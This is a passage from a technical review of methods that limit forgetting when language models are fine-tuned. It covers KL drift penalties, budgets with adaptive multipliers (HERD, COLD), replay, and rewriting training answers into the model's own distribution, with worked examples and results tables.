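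Riemer and colleagues also point out that LoRA, a common technique that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, removes the need to hold a second model in memory. Switching off the added weights recovers the anchor.

Running the anchor only once also saves computation, and this is possible because neither the anchor nor the saved answers change during training. Storing its full output is impractical at this scale, because three million saved tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 would take about 900 gigabytes at two bytes per score. *HERD* (Sun, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) instead stores the final hidden state, the vector of a few thousand numbers that the model's output layer turns into logits. With 2,500 numbers per position, the same three million tokens would take about 15 gigabytes. This works only if training leaves the output layer unchanged, as it does in *HERD*.

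### Dark Experience Replay

Storing old outputs is an older idea from image classification. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) began with a KL penalty on old data, but they wanted a method for data streams without clear task boundaries, where there is no obvious moment to save a checkpoint. Their method (DER) therefore keeps a buffer of some of the images with the logits the network gave them at the time. Later training penalises the squared distance between the stored and current logits, which approximates the KL divergence when the output probabilities are soft. Every image seen so far has an equal chance of being in the buffer.

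DER's anchor is thus a mixture of many past networks, one for each moment an image entered the buffer. Some of those networks were still learning the task, which may be why DER++, a variant that also trains on the correct labels, does better. In *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026) compared the two on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, split into a sequence of tasks. With 1,000 stored images, DER reached 50 per cent accuracy and DER++ reached 67 per cent.

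Squared distance suits language models less well because it gives every token the same weight. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 1, the squared distance rises by 1 while the KL divergence rises by less than a millionth of a nat. Most of the penalty could fall on tokens that the model almost never uses.

### Why one coefficient does not suit every task

A fixed λ allows different amounts of drift on different tasks. Suppose that moving the weights a distance s lowers the new task's loss by g · s and causes a drift of s²/2 on the old prompts. The total loss is lowest at s = g/λ, where the drift is g²/(2λ²). With λ = 1, a task with g = 0.1 causes a drift of 0.005 nats and a task with g = 1 causes 0.5 nats, so a loss ten times as steep causes a hundred times the drift. To hold both tasks to 0.02 nats, the trainer would need λ = 0.5 for the first and λ = 5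 for the second.

Differences of this size occur in practice. In Sun and colleagues' sequence of 25 tasks, the training loss started above 2.5 nats per token on Python completion and three other tasks, and below 0.25 on six of the last nine. Published coefficients vary as widely. *InstructReplay* uses 0.25, while most of the fixed-penalty experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* use 10. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) gives the two terms weights that sum to one, which makes the balance easier to read but is equivalent to choosing λ.

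There is some evidence that one value of λ can work across models and datasets. Shi and colleagues chose λ = 0.25 from four values using two models and the engineering data, and it then worked well on a third model and on the biomedical data without further tuning. But in all of these runs the models learned short factual answers over 300 steps, so the losses probably had similar scales. The choice of λ still mattered, because with λ = 4 one model forgot slightly less but learned a quarter less than it otherwise would have.

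Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against fixed coefficients where a requirement is firm. Finding the right value takes repeated training runs, seven in their example of a network that had to use at most half its weights. Sometimes no value works. Suppose we want to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, but cos x + c · sin x is always lowest at one end of the range. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where cos x is at its highest. If new-task loss and drift trade off in this way, a small change in λ could switch a model from too much drift to almost no learning. It is unclear how often this happens with language models.

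### Budgets and multipliers

The alternative is to state the limit itself:

minimise L_new(θ) subject to drift ≤ ε

The budget ε is in nats, so it means the same thing whatever the scale of the new task's loss. To enforce it, the trainer keeps a penalty in the loss but adjusts its weight, called a multiplier, during training. Sun and colleagues update theirs after every step by the rule

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · min( 1, D/ε − 1 ) )

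where D is the measured drift, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5. The drift enters the loss with weight λ/ε. The table applies the rule to a made-up series of measurements, starting from λ = 0.

| Measured drift | D/ε − 1 | Change in λ | New λ | Weight on drift at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.4 | none (already 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.19 | 2.8, capped at 1 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 16 |
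| 0.10 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 0.04 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 0.02 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 20 |

While the drift is within budget and λ is zero, the model trains as if there were no penalty. λ rises only while the drift exceeds the budget, and falls once the drift is back within it. In the example with the two values of g, such a rule would bring the penalty weight to about 0.5 for one task and 5 for the other without tuning. The rule reacts late, though, because the step that first exceeds the budget carries no penalty. It can also overshoot and oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version to solve the cosine problem.

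A budget may also be impossible to meet. *Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023), which limits the loss on stored examples instead of the KL divergence, shows that a solution exists if the limits are loose enough relative to the distance between the tasks' best solutions. Model size also matters. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a network with six million parameters had no spare capacity after very long pretraining, so it could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English. When no solution exists, the multiplier keeps rising and the penalty outweighs the new task's loss. A persistently high multiplier is therefore a sign that the budget may be too tight. Elenter and colleagues show that the multiplier's value roughly indicates how much the new task's loss would fall if the trainer loosened the limit, and they use these values to give difficult tasks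 more room in the replay buffer.

### HERD's drift control

HERD trains a model on the eight TRACE tasks followed by 17 others. In each stage, it trains a new set of LoRA weights on the new task by self-distillation. The teacher is the previous checkpoint, prompted with the correct answer and written instructions for the task. Both models compute probabilities along the correct answer, whereas in SDFT the student generates the text.

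Two budgets limit drift during this training. Sun and colleagues measure drift on probes, each consisting of a prompt and up to 32 tokens from the start of the anchor's greedy answer. They sort the probes into groups and compute

D = largest group average of KL( π_anchor || π_θ ) per token

They use only the opening because it usually determines the format of the answer. In an earlier example, a drift of 2 nats on the first token averaged 0.01 nats over 200 tokens, well within a budget of 0.05. Over 32 tokens, the same drift averages 0.0625 nats and exceeds the budget.

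The drift budget applies to the worst group because a mean can hide a collapse on one task. If nineteen old tasks each have a drift of 0.01 and a twentieth has a drift of 0.5, the mean is about 0.035, which is still within budget.

HERD uses two anchors. The first is the previous checkpoint, with up to eight probes for each earlier task still in its memory. The second is the original model, with 48 probes from mathematics, instruction-following and other general data. Each anchor has its own multiplier and a budget of 0.05 nats per token.

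Measuring drift from the previous checkpoint limits the change in each stage, but five stages that use their full budgets and move the model in the same direction could add up to a drift of about 1.25 nats per token. Measuring it from the original model limits drift over the whole sequence, but doesn't protect skills the original model lacked. The original model scored at most 12 per cent on FOMC, ScienceQA, Python completion and the two arithmetic tasks, so pulling the model back towards its answers on those tasks would undo later learning.

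Each of the 32 updates in a stage has four steps:

1. The trainer runs the current model on all the probes and measures both drifts.
2. It computes the distillation loss on 32 new-task examples. For each multiplier above zero, it adds the drift of the worst group, weighted by λ/ε.
3. The optimiser updates the LoRA weights.
4. The trainer adjusts both multipliers, using the drifts from step 1.

At the end of each stage, the trainer merges the LoRA weights into the model, and the merged model serves as the previous checkpoint for the next stage. Total training time was within 3 per cent of plain sequential fine-tuning with LoRA, because the probes are few and short and the anchors' hidden states are stored.

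On FOMC, the central bank task that collapsed in the TRACE experiment, plain sequential fine-tuning scored 5 per cent after a stage that taught free-text summaries. The model was writing "dovish" or "hawkish" instead of the required letter, and counting those words as correct raises the score to 82 per cent. This supports the suspicion that much of the forgetting on FOMC is a change of format. HERD's FOMC probes began with the letter, so the same shift raised the measured drift to between 0.114 and 0.136 in three runs. The control raised the multiplier to between 0.76 and 1.99, the drift fell back to between 0.020 and 0.051, and the FOMC score stayed at 75 to 80 per cent.

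Drift from the previous checkpoint exceeded its budget at some point in 9 of the 25 stages. Drift from the original model did so in 11, and once reached 0.324. Averaged over the three runs, both kinds of drift were within budget at the end of every stage.

The budgets guarantee little by themselves. At 0.05 nats per token, the square-root bound permits a loss of 22 points for a two-token answer and 89 points for a 32-token answer. Strictly, the bound applies only to sampled answers, not greedy ones. HERD also has no fixed anchor for skills learned during the sequence, because it recomputes their probes from each new checkpoint. Storing the hidden states of eight probes at the end of each task's stage would provide one and take only a megabyte or two per task. The case for HERD therefore rests on its test results, in which it forgot less than every other weight-updating method that avoided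 collapse.

### Checking an update after training

A trainer can also apply a budget once an update is complete. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) does this for a model that learns facts through a series of LoRA updates. Before merging an update, the program measures how much the update would change the model's answers to questions from earlier updates. If the change exceeds the budget, a binary search finds the largest fraction of the update that stays within it. If even the smallest permitted fraction exceeds the budget, the program rejects the update.

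One version of this gate limits the reverse KL, estimated on answers from the updated model, to 0.7 bits per token (about 0.49 nats, nearly ten times HERD's budget). Another limits the fall in accuracy on earlier questions to 7 per cent, and a third limits the model's loss of confidence in its own answers. Hoy and Celik tested all three on Qwen2.5-7B over 12 sequences of eight updates. The gates led to similar drift, but the accuracy gate improved performance most. Hoy and Celik ran each test twice and reported the better result, so the ranking is uncertain. It does agree with the theory, since drift includes changes that don't matter to the evaluator as well as changes that do. A trainer who has old questions with known answers can check accuracy directly.

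Scaling down an update after training is cruder than penalising drift during training. Halving a small update cuts its drift to about a quarter but also loses roughly half of the learning. A penalty can steer the optimiser towards different weights that achieve as much learning with less drift. The gate also limits each merge separately, and cumulative drift rose steadily over the eight updates.

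### What a finite memory can guarantee

Shah and colleagues analyse how well a trainer can control forgetting with only a few stored examples of each task. The "drift" in their title is a term from control theory and has nothing to do with the KL divergence. Their method, COLD, limits the rise in loss on stored examples and keeps a running total of violations for each old task k:

Q_k ← max( 0, Q_k + rise in loss on task k's stored examples − δ )

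While learning a new task, it minimises

V · L_new + Σₖ Q_k · (rise in loss on task k's stored examples)

Q_k acts as a multiplier that changes once per task, and V sets the importance of the new task. Shah and colleagues compare COLD with an ideal learner that keeps the loss on every old task's stored examples close to its minimum. If COLD solves each minimisation exactly and the losses don't change too much between tasks, its average excess loss on new tasks is at most proportional to 1/V, and the average Q_k is at most proportional to V. Raising V therefore improves the guarantee for new tasks and weakens the one for old tasks.

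The amount of forgetting this rule allows depends on which earlier model the rise in loss is measured against. If it is the previous checkpoint, summing the rule over n later tasks bounds the total rise on task k's stored examples by n · δ + Q_k. With δ = 0.01 nats and 24 later tasks, that is 0.24 nats plus Q_k. If it is the best past model for task k, the rise is at most δ + Q_k, however many tasks follow.

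These limits apply to the stored examples. Elenter and colleagues give a statistical argument for extending them to the rest of an old task when the examples are drawn at random. Under some regularity conditions, the gap between the average loss on n stored examples and the true average shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many examples. If training ruins the answers to 5 per cent of a task's prompts, eight random probes will include none of those prompts 66 per cent of the time. If it ruins 20 per cent, they will still miss the damage 17 per cent of the time. HERD also favours examples that are hard for the model instead of sampling at random, which may reveal damage sooner but means the statistical guarantee doesn't apply.

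### Prompts unlike the sample

A larger sample doesn't prevent drift on the kinds of prompt it leaves out. Near the anchor, the penalty follows the quadratic approximation behind EWC, and Shi and colleagues show that its curvature depends only on the stored answers. A weight change that leaves the outputs on those answers unchanged therefore adds nothing to the penalty, however large λ is, but it can still make the model drift on other prompts.

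They tested how much coverage matters by applying the same penalty, with λ = 0.25, to different text. The table gives results in percentage points, averaged over three models and two sets of new facts. Average forgetting is measured across five general benchmarks.

| Text under the KL penalty | Change in instruction following | Change in Python programming | Average forgetting | Gain on new facts |
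|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −30.5 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new task's answers | −43.3 | −21.4 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | −14.2 | −15.9 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The model's answers to general instructions | −2.6 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The new task's answers supplied only about a tenth as many token positions as the instructions, which may partly explain their poor result. The unprompted text had as many tokens as the answers to instructions, so that comparison is fairer. Fine-tuning had mainly damaged the way the models answered users. Without a penalty, the median reply to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, much like the short answers in the new data. Unprompted text doesn't use the chat format, where this change occurred.

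*Forgetting in Language Models* recommends unprompted text because it is hard to collect prompts that represent everything a chat model can do. Its tests on a chat model showed almost no forgetting with this text, but they used only multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the score on a test of that kind fell by just 0.4 points even without a penalty, so such tests can fail to detect forgetting.

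The evidence for using general instructions is similarly limited, because they cover much the same skills as the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues note that they did not test abilities absent from the stored prompts, such as safety behaviour or using very long texts.

HERD's memory keeps the examples that the model finds hardest, so a task that the model has learned well can lose all its probes. By the last stage, nine or ten of the 24 earlier tasks had none left. One of these tasks, copying out the sentence that supports a given answer, lost its last probe at stage 17. Its score then fell from 83 to 52 per cent by the end of one run, but stayed above 90 per cent in the other two. Sun and colleagues suggest reserving a minimum number of probes for every task.

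Probes can also be too short. On prompts that set a minimum word count, HERD's answers began like the original model's but stopped after about 250 words, where the original wrote about 500. Only 18 to 24 per cent of HERD's answers met the requirements by the end, compared with 94 per cent for the original model. The probes covered only the first 32 tokens, so the early stop did not count towards the budget.

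Each group's drift is still an average, so it can stay within budget even when a few prompts are badly affected. In two of the three runs, drift from the original model stayed within budget, but the final model answered some of the 200 school mathematics problems with a bare number instead of working through them (44 problems in one run and 60 in the other). *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes a stricter form of constrained training, in which each example has its own limit and its own multiplier. Applying these limits to drift would constrain each sampled prompt separately, but would still not cover prompts outside the sample.

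## Rewriting the new task's answers

The penalties in *InstructReplay* and HERD require an anchor model's outputs and substitutes for old prompts. Another approach avoids both requirements by replacing each gold answer, before training, with a correct answer that is already likely under the model, and then running ordinary SFT.

Rewriting the answers works by shrinking the cross-entropy gradient. Training pushes up the logit of each target token with a strength of one minus the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 gets 0.99. A gold answer by another writer usually contains many improbable tokens that have little to do with whether it is right, such as those that produce an unfamiliar layout. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that these tokens drive forgetting, because fitting them moves the weights in directions that disrupt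 earlier behaviour. When an answer is phrased the model's own way, most of the remaining push comes from what the task requires.

### The closest distribution that is always correct

A lemma in *RL's Razor* identifies the best replacement. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) the probability that the model gives one of them, which must be above zero. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers gives the distribution

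q*(y) = p(y) / p(S) for correct answers, and 0 for the rest

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that q* has the smallest KL(q || p) of all distributions q that are always correct. To see why, take any such q. For correct answers, p(y) = p(S) · q*(y), so

KL(q || p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / (p(S) · q*(y)) ) = KL(q || q*) + log( 1 / p(S) )

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is zero if q = q* and positive otherwise, which proves the lemma.

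The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and is wrong half the time.

| Answers after training | KL(q \|\| p), in nats |
|---|---|
| Filtered own answers: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Always the commoner correct answer | 0.92 |
| Always the rarer correct answer | 2.30 |

If the dataset contained the rarer answer, SFT would move the model 1.61 nats further than the task requires. The minimum shift, log(1/p(S)), applies to every training method, including reinforcement learning. It is 0.69 nats for a model that is right half the time and 4.6 nats for one that is right 1% of the time.

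The lemma uses the reverse KL, whereas the forgetting law in the same paper uses the forward KL. The forward KL is infinite for any model that never gives the old wrong answers. But for any success rate below 100 per cent, keeping the correct answers in their old proportions also minimises the forward KL, so the advice is the same for either direction.

Shenfeld and colleagues also use the lemma to explain reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a policy gradient step moves the model towards its own filtered distribution. Under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to the closest always-correct distribution that the model can represent. The paper acknowledges that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions.

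### Oracle labels and four training objectives

In ParityMNIST, the toy problem where any digit of the right parity counts as correct, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate q* exactly. For each image they took the starting network's probabilities for the ten digits, removed those of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest and drew a label from them. They compared these "oracle" labels with two arbitrary schemes, one that labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and one that used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. For a network that starts with a probability of 0.2 on each of the five correct digits, the arbitrary schemes require 1.61 and 0.92 nats of drift, and the oracle labels require none.

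The finding that SFT on these labels forgets less than reinforcement learning rests on about 500 runs per method, covering 15 learning rates, so a lucky setting is unlikely to explain it. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a network with SFT on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched the reinforcement-learning network's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution the network ends up with than on the algorithm. However, both tests used only this small image network, where each answer is a single label.

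*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a possible mechanism, also in a very simple model, a linear classifier. The labels can all be correct and still arbitrarily favor one of several equally good answers. Fitting that preference can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients and a symmetric starting point does not favor any one correct answer, so it avoids this interference.

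With language models, Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it samples from the current model or because it also learns from wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Objective | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No |
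| SFT | GPT-4o | No |
| SimPO | GPT-4o for correct answers, an external model for wrong ones | Yes |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling new answers from the model at each step and running SFT on the correct ones. Its trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar to GRPO's, while SimPO's was similar to SFT's. At the same accuracy, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which both use the model's own samples, also caused much less drift on the chemistry questions. So, at least on this one task, how much the model forgot depended on the source of the answers, not on whether training included wrong ones.

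Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute to *RL's Razor* a method named "RazorSFT", which replaces the current task's gold answers with the model's own verified samples. But *RL's Razor* says, "We do not introduce a new training algorithm", although its experiments support this approach. The closest method it tested on language models is 1–0 Reinforce, which draws new samples throughout training.

### How fresh the samples must be

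Sampling answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so a trainer would prefer to generate them all once. *Retaining by Doing* (October 2025) tests whether this is enough to limit forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen chat models with one to eight billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in accuracy across the other two tasks, one mathematics benchmark, and two safety benchmarks.

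SFT used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table compares SFT with GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler method that does not compare an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
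|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE often improved less than SFT on the new task, which by itself would reduce forgetting. But when Qwen 7B trained on Countdown, the two methods made similar gains, and SFT lost 29 points on other tasks while REINFORCE lost none.

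These GRPO runs included a KL penalty towards the initial model, with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it made little difference to the balance between gains on the new task and forgetting, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, not KL regularisation, accounts for most of GRPO's resistance to forgetting. On the MRCL image-reasoning tasks, however, the same kind of penalty cut forgetting by about 40 per cent. These findings are compatible because GRPO forgot heavily over the five MRCL stages, while in most of these single-stage runs there was almost no forgetting to prevent.

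To test answers generated only once, they sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept every correct one and ran SFT for two epochs (passes over the data). They call this Self-SFT. For the two smallest models they also report the forward KL from the initial model on the new task:

| Model and new task | Loss elsewhere: SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO | KL: SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
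| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 | 1,254.7 | 796.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 47.8 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 846.6 | 896.1 | 34.9 |

Self-SFT forgot more than SFT in three of the six cases, although it trained on the filtered answers that are best according to the lemma. The lemma still holds, but it assumes that the model learns the whole filtered distribution, while the training set contains only a few samples from it. If a model memorises one sampled answer per prompt, the average drift is log(1/p(S)) plus the entropy of q*. In the example with two correct answers, that is 0.69 + 0.50 = 1.19 nats. The entropy of a long answer can be far larger, since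 100 tokens at 0.3 nats each add 30 nats. The KL figures fit this explanation, as Self-SFT moved the models many times further than GRPO did. The explanation also accounts for why the oracle labels worked so well, because the entropy of a single digit label is small.

The learning rate of 0.0001 used for these small models probably contributed too. Lowering it to 0.00001 reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

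Resampling the answers during training prevents most of the forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates new answers at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters reached about the same new-task accuracy as with SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting. If a model could fit q* perfectly, resampling would change nothing, because q* contains only correct answers and filtering it again would leave it unchanged. The benefit must therefore come from imperfect fitting. New samples make it harder to memorise particular texts, and they reflect how the model has changed since the last round.

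Chen, Razin and colleagues also ran SFT on answers that another model had produced during its GRPO training. This gave slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO, so a trainer can reuse such answers and get results close to GRPO's.

Other experiments also found that one round of sampling is not enough. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the initial model received extra information in its prompt, and SFT on its successful answers led to less learning and more forgetting than distillation with continually sampled answers. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) trained a 1.7B reasoning model on its own verified solutions, one for each problem it solved within 32 attempts. Merging the weights of different models gave about the same new-task score as plain SFT on these solutions, but old-task performance was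 about eight points higher, so plain SFT had caused avoidable forgetting even with self-generated data.

### Rewriting by prompt

When every sample is wrong, filtering leaves nothing to train on. A simple remedy is to show the model the gold answer and ask for a version in its own words. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) does this with one short template, which presents the gold answer as a reference and asks the model to use it as a guide. For mathematics, a program compares the rewrite's final answer with the gold one and keeps the original text if they differ. The model then trains on the resulting answers with ordinary SFT.

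They named the method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a name it shares with the 2026 method that uses a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) use "SDFT" for the 2026 method, while other papers from the same year use it for Yang's. Unlike the later method, Yang's uses no teacher during training.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets, using LoRA:

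| Training data | Test | Before training | After SFT on gold answers | After SFT on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | School mathematics | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| School mathematics | Chat quality | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| School mathematics | Safe replies under attack | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Function calls | Function calls | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Function calls | School mathematics | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
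| Code | Code | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
| Code | Function calls | 19.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

Chat quality, measured as the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model, fell by more than 40 points after SFT on the terse gold solutions but did not fall after SFT on the rewrites. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of data. As in the *InstructReplay* experiments, fine-tuning had mostly damaged the way the model replies, which a rewrite can preserve. Safety and function calling recovered only partly.

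Yang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of gold answers and rewrites. As the share of rewrites rose, the model's replies to a set of harmful requests stayed closer to the original model's, and its benchmark scores improved. They measured closeness by text similarity instead of KL divergence. However, they used prompts from outside the new task, which few studies of rewriting do.

A rewrite can also introduce errors. *RAFT* (2026) warns that rewrites may drift from the original meaning, and uses several models to score each one. A final number is easy to check, but many tasks don't have answers that can be checked this way.

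### A trained rewriting model

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out a flaw in prompted rewriting. The model writes the new text with the gold answer and the rewriting instructions in its prompt, but during SFT the prompt contains only the question. Text that was likely under the first prompt may be unlikely under the second. They therefore train a rewriting model, a copy of the original with LoRA weights, to produce text that is likely given the question alone.

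GRPO trains the rewriting model using ten candidate rewrites for each problem. A candidate gets zero reward unless its final answer is right and a judge model finds its reasoning valid. A candidate that passes gets a reward of 1 plus two bonuses. The first increases with the text's per-token probability under the original model given only the question. The second rewards candidates that differ in content from the other valid ones. After this training, the rewriting model writes one solution for each problem in a separate set of 50,000, and the gold solution stays in place wherever the rewrite fails the check.

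The comparison includes the method from *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the model's own solution if it is correct and otherwise uses a prompted rewrite. The table averages results over two Llama models and one Mistral model, with one to seven billion parameters, trained on mathematics.

| Training answers | Gain in mathematics (points) | Loss on general benchmarks (points) |
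|---|---|---|
| Gold solutions | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Prompted rewrites (Yang and colleagues) | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Own solutions, else prompted rewrites (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Trained rewriting model | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The trained model's rewrites prevented about two thirds of the forgetting and kept over 90 per cent of the gain. The paper's main figure for the reduction in forgetting, 12.34 per cent, is smaller because it is the difference between two relative losses. The prompted methods look much weaker here than in Yang's experiments. They reduced forgetting by a third but halved the gain, so the models lost more general skill per point gained in mathematics than they did with the gold solutions.

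An ablation on the 3B model suggests that the probability bonus matters most. Without it, the drop in general benchmark scores grew from 2.1 to 5.8 points, which is worse than with prompted rewrites. Just as many rewrites passed the check. Since the tasks and checks stayed the same, this is good evidence that likely answers cause less forgetting.

However, the bonus favours the most probable correct answers, whereas the lemma's distribution keeps all of them in proportion. In the earlier example, this would mean 0.92 nats of drift instead of 0.69. Because the bonus averages over tokens, it can also reward padding. In the paper's sample problem, the average loss per token was 0.74 for the gold solution, 0.63 for the prompted rewrite and 0.44 for the trained model's version, which is visibly longer than the prompted one and has predictable headings for each step.

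### Tasks the model cannot yet do

All these methods work best when the model already succeeds some of the time. With five samples per prompt, a model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that chance falls to 5 per cent, so filtering mostly discards the problems from which the model could learn the most.

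Seeing the solution helps the model rewrite it correctly, but some rewrites still fail. In the experiments by Wang, Jian and colleagues, 60 to 77 per cent of the trained model's rewrites passed the check, compared with 53 to 69 per cent of the prompted ones. Gold solutions replaced the rewrites that failed. Dropping these gold solutions from the 3B model's data reduced the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.3 and raised the general score by only half a point, so the unfamiliar solutions were worth including.

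Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, offer a way to approach q* without waiting for the model to succeed unaided. Their algorithm starts from the expert's answer and repeatedly proposes a changed version that keeps the essential content. It accepts the new version with probability

min( 1, [ p(new) · κ(old | new) ] / [ p(old) · κ(new | old) ] )

where p is the original model's probability and κ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Suppose the expert gave the rarer correct answer in the earlier example, and each step proposes switching to the other correct answer. The algorithm always accepts a switch to the commoner answer and accepts a switch back a quarter of the time. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the model is 2.30 nats at the start, then 0.92, 0.70 and 0.69 after one, two and three steps.

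Karan and colleagues prove that this divergence never rises from one step to the next, so stopping early is safe. For long answers, reaching q* could take exponentially many steps, so they use an approximation that builds up the text in blocks. With chemistry questions as the new task, SFT on the resulting answers scored higher than ordinary SFT and on-policy self-distillation on both the new task and old skills.

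However, rewriting cannot reduce the drift below log(1/p(S)). If a model gives a new fact a probability of one in a million, learning to state it reliably takes at least 13.8 nats of drift on that prompt, whatever words surround it. *MixSD* is designed to include the new information while keeping the rest of the answer close to the model's own distribution.

None of these methods measures drift on old prompts when preparing the data, which is their more basic limit. Like the 2026 version of SDFT, they rely on the variable link between new-task drift and forgetting. In the bell-curve simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the new target moved further from the starting point. When Yang and colleagues trained on rewritten code, the model's function-calling score still fell from 19.6 to 8.0. The procedure could not have revealed that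 loss because it never ran the model on a function-calling prompt.

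## Replay of the model's own answers as a sampled KL penalty

Rewriting the new task's answers still leaves old prompts out of training. Replay puts old prompts, or substitutes for them, back into the data, and the trainer must choose answers to pair with them. If the answers are random samples from the previous checkpoint, cross-entropy on them has the same average gradient as the forward KL penalty in *InstructReplay* and HERD, so replaying them applies that penalty with sampling noise.

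### Cross-entropy on the old model's answers

By Störk's relation, the rise in cross-entropy on the old model's own answers equals the forward KL. Before training, that cross-entropy is the entropy of the previous checkpoint, H(π_old), so

average cross-entropy on samples from π_old = KL(π_old || π_θ) + H(π_old)

Training can't change the entropy, so the two losses have the same gradient. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Martin Marek and colleagues use this identity to compare the two kinds of training.

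The identity also converts a share of the data into a penalty coefficient. If a fraction r of the tokens in each batch are replayed answers, and the loss averages over all tokens, then

loss = (1 − r) · L_new + r · L_replay = (1 − r) · [ L_new + r/(1 − r) · L_replay ]

A mix with a replay fraction of r corresponds to a coefficient of λ = r/(1 − r). The coefficient of 0.25 in *InstructReplay* corresponds to a mix with 20 per cent replay, and a coefficient of 10 to one with 91 per cent.

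The identity holds only for unfiltered samples from the old model at temperature 1. Keeping only the correct answers changes the target distribution, and so does lowering the temperature, which favours the more probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 appear in the proportions 0.94 and 0.06, so training on these samples would make the model more certain than it was.

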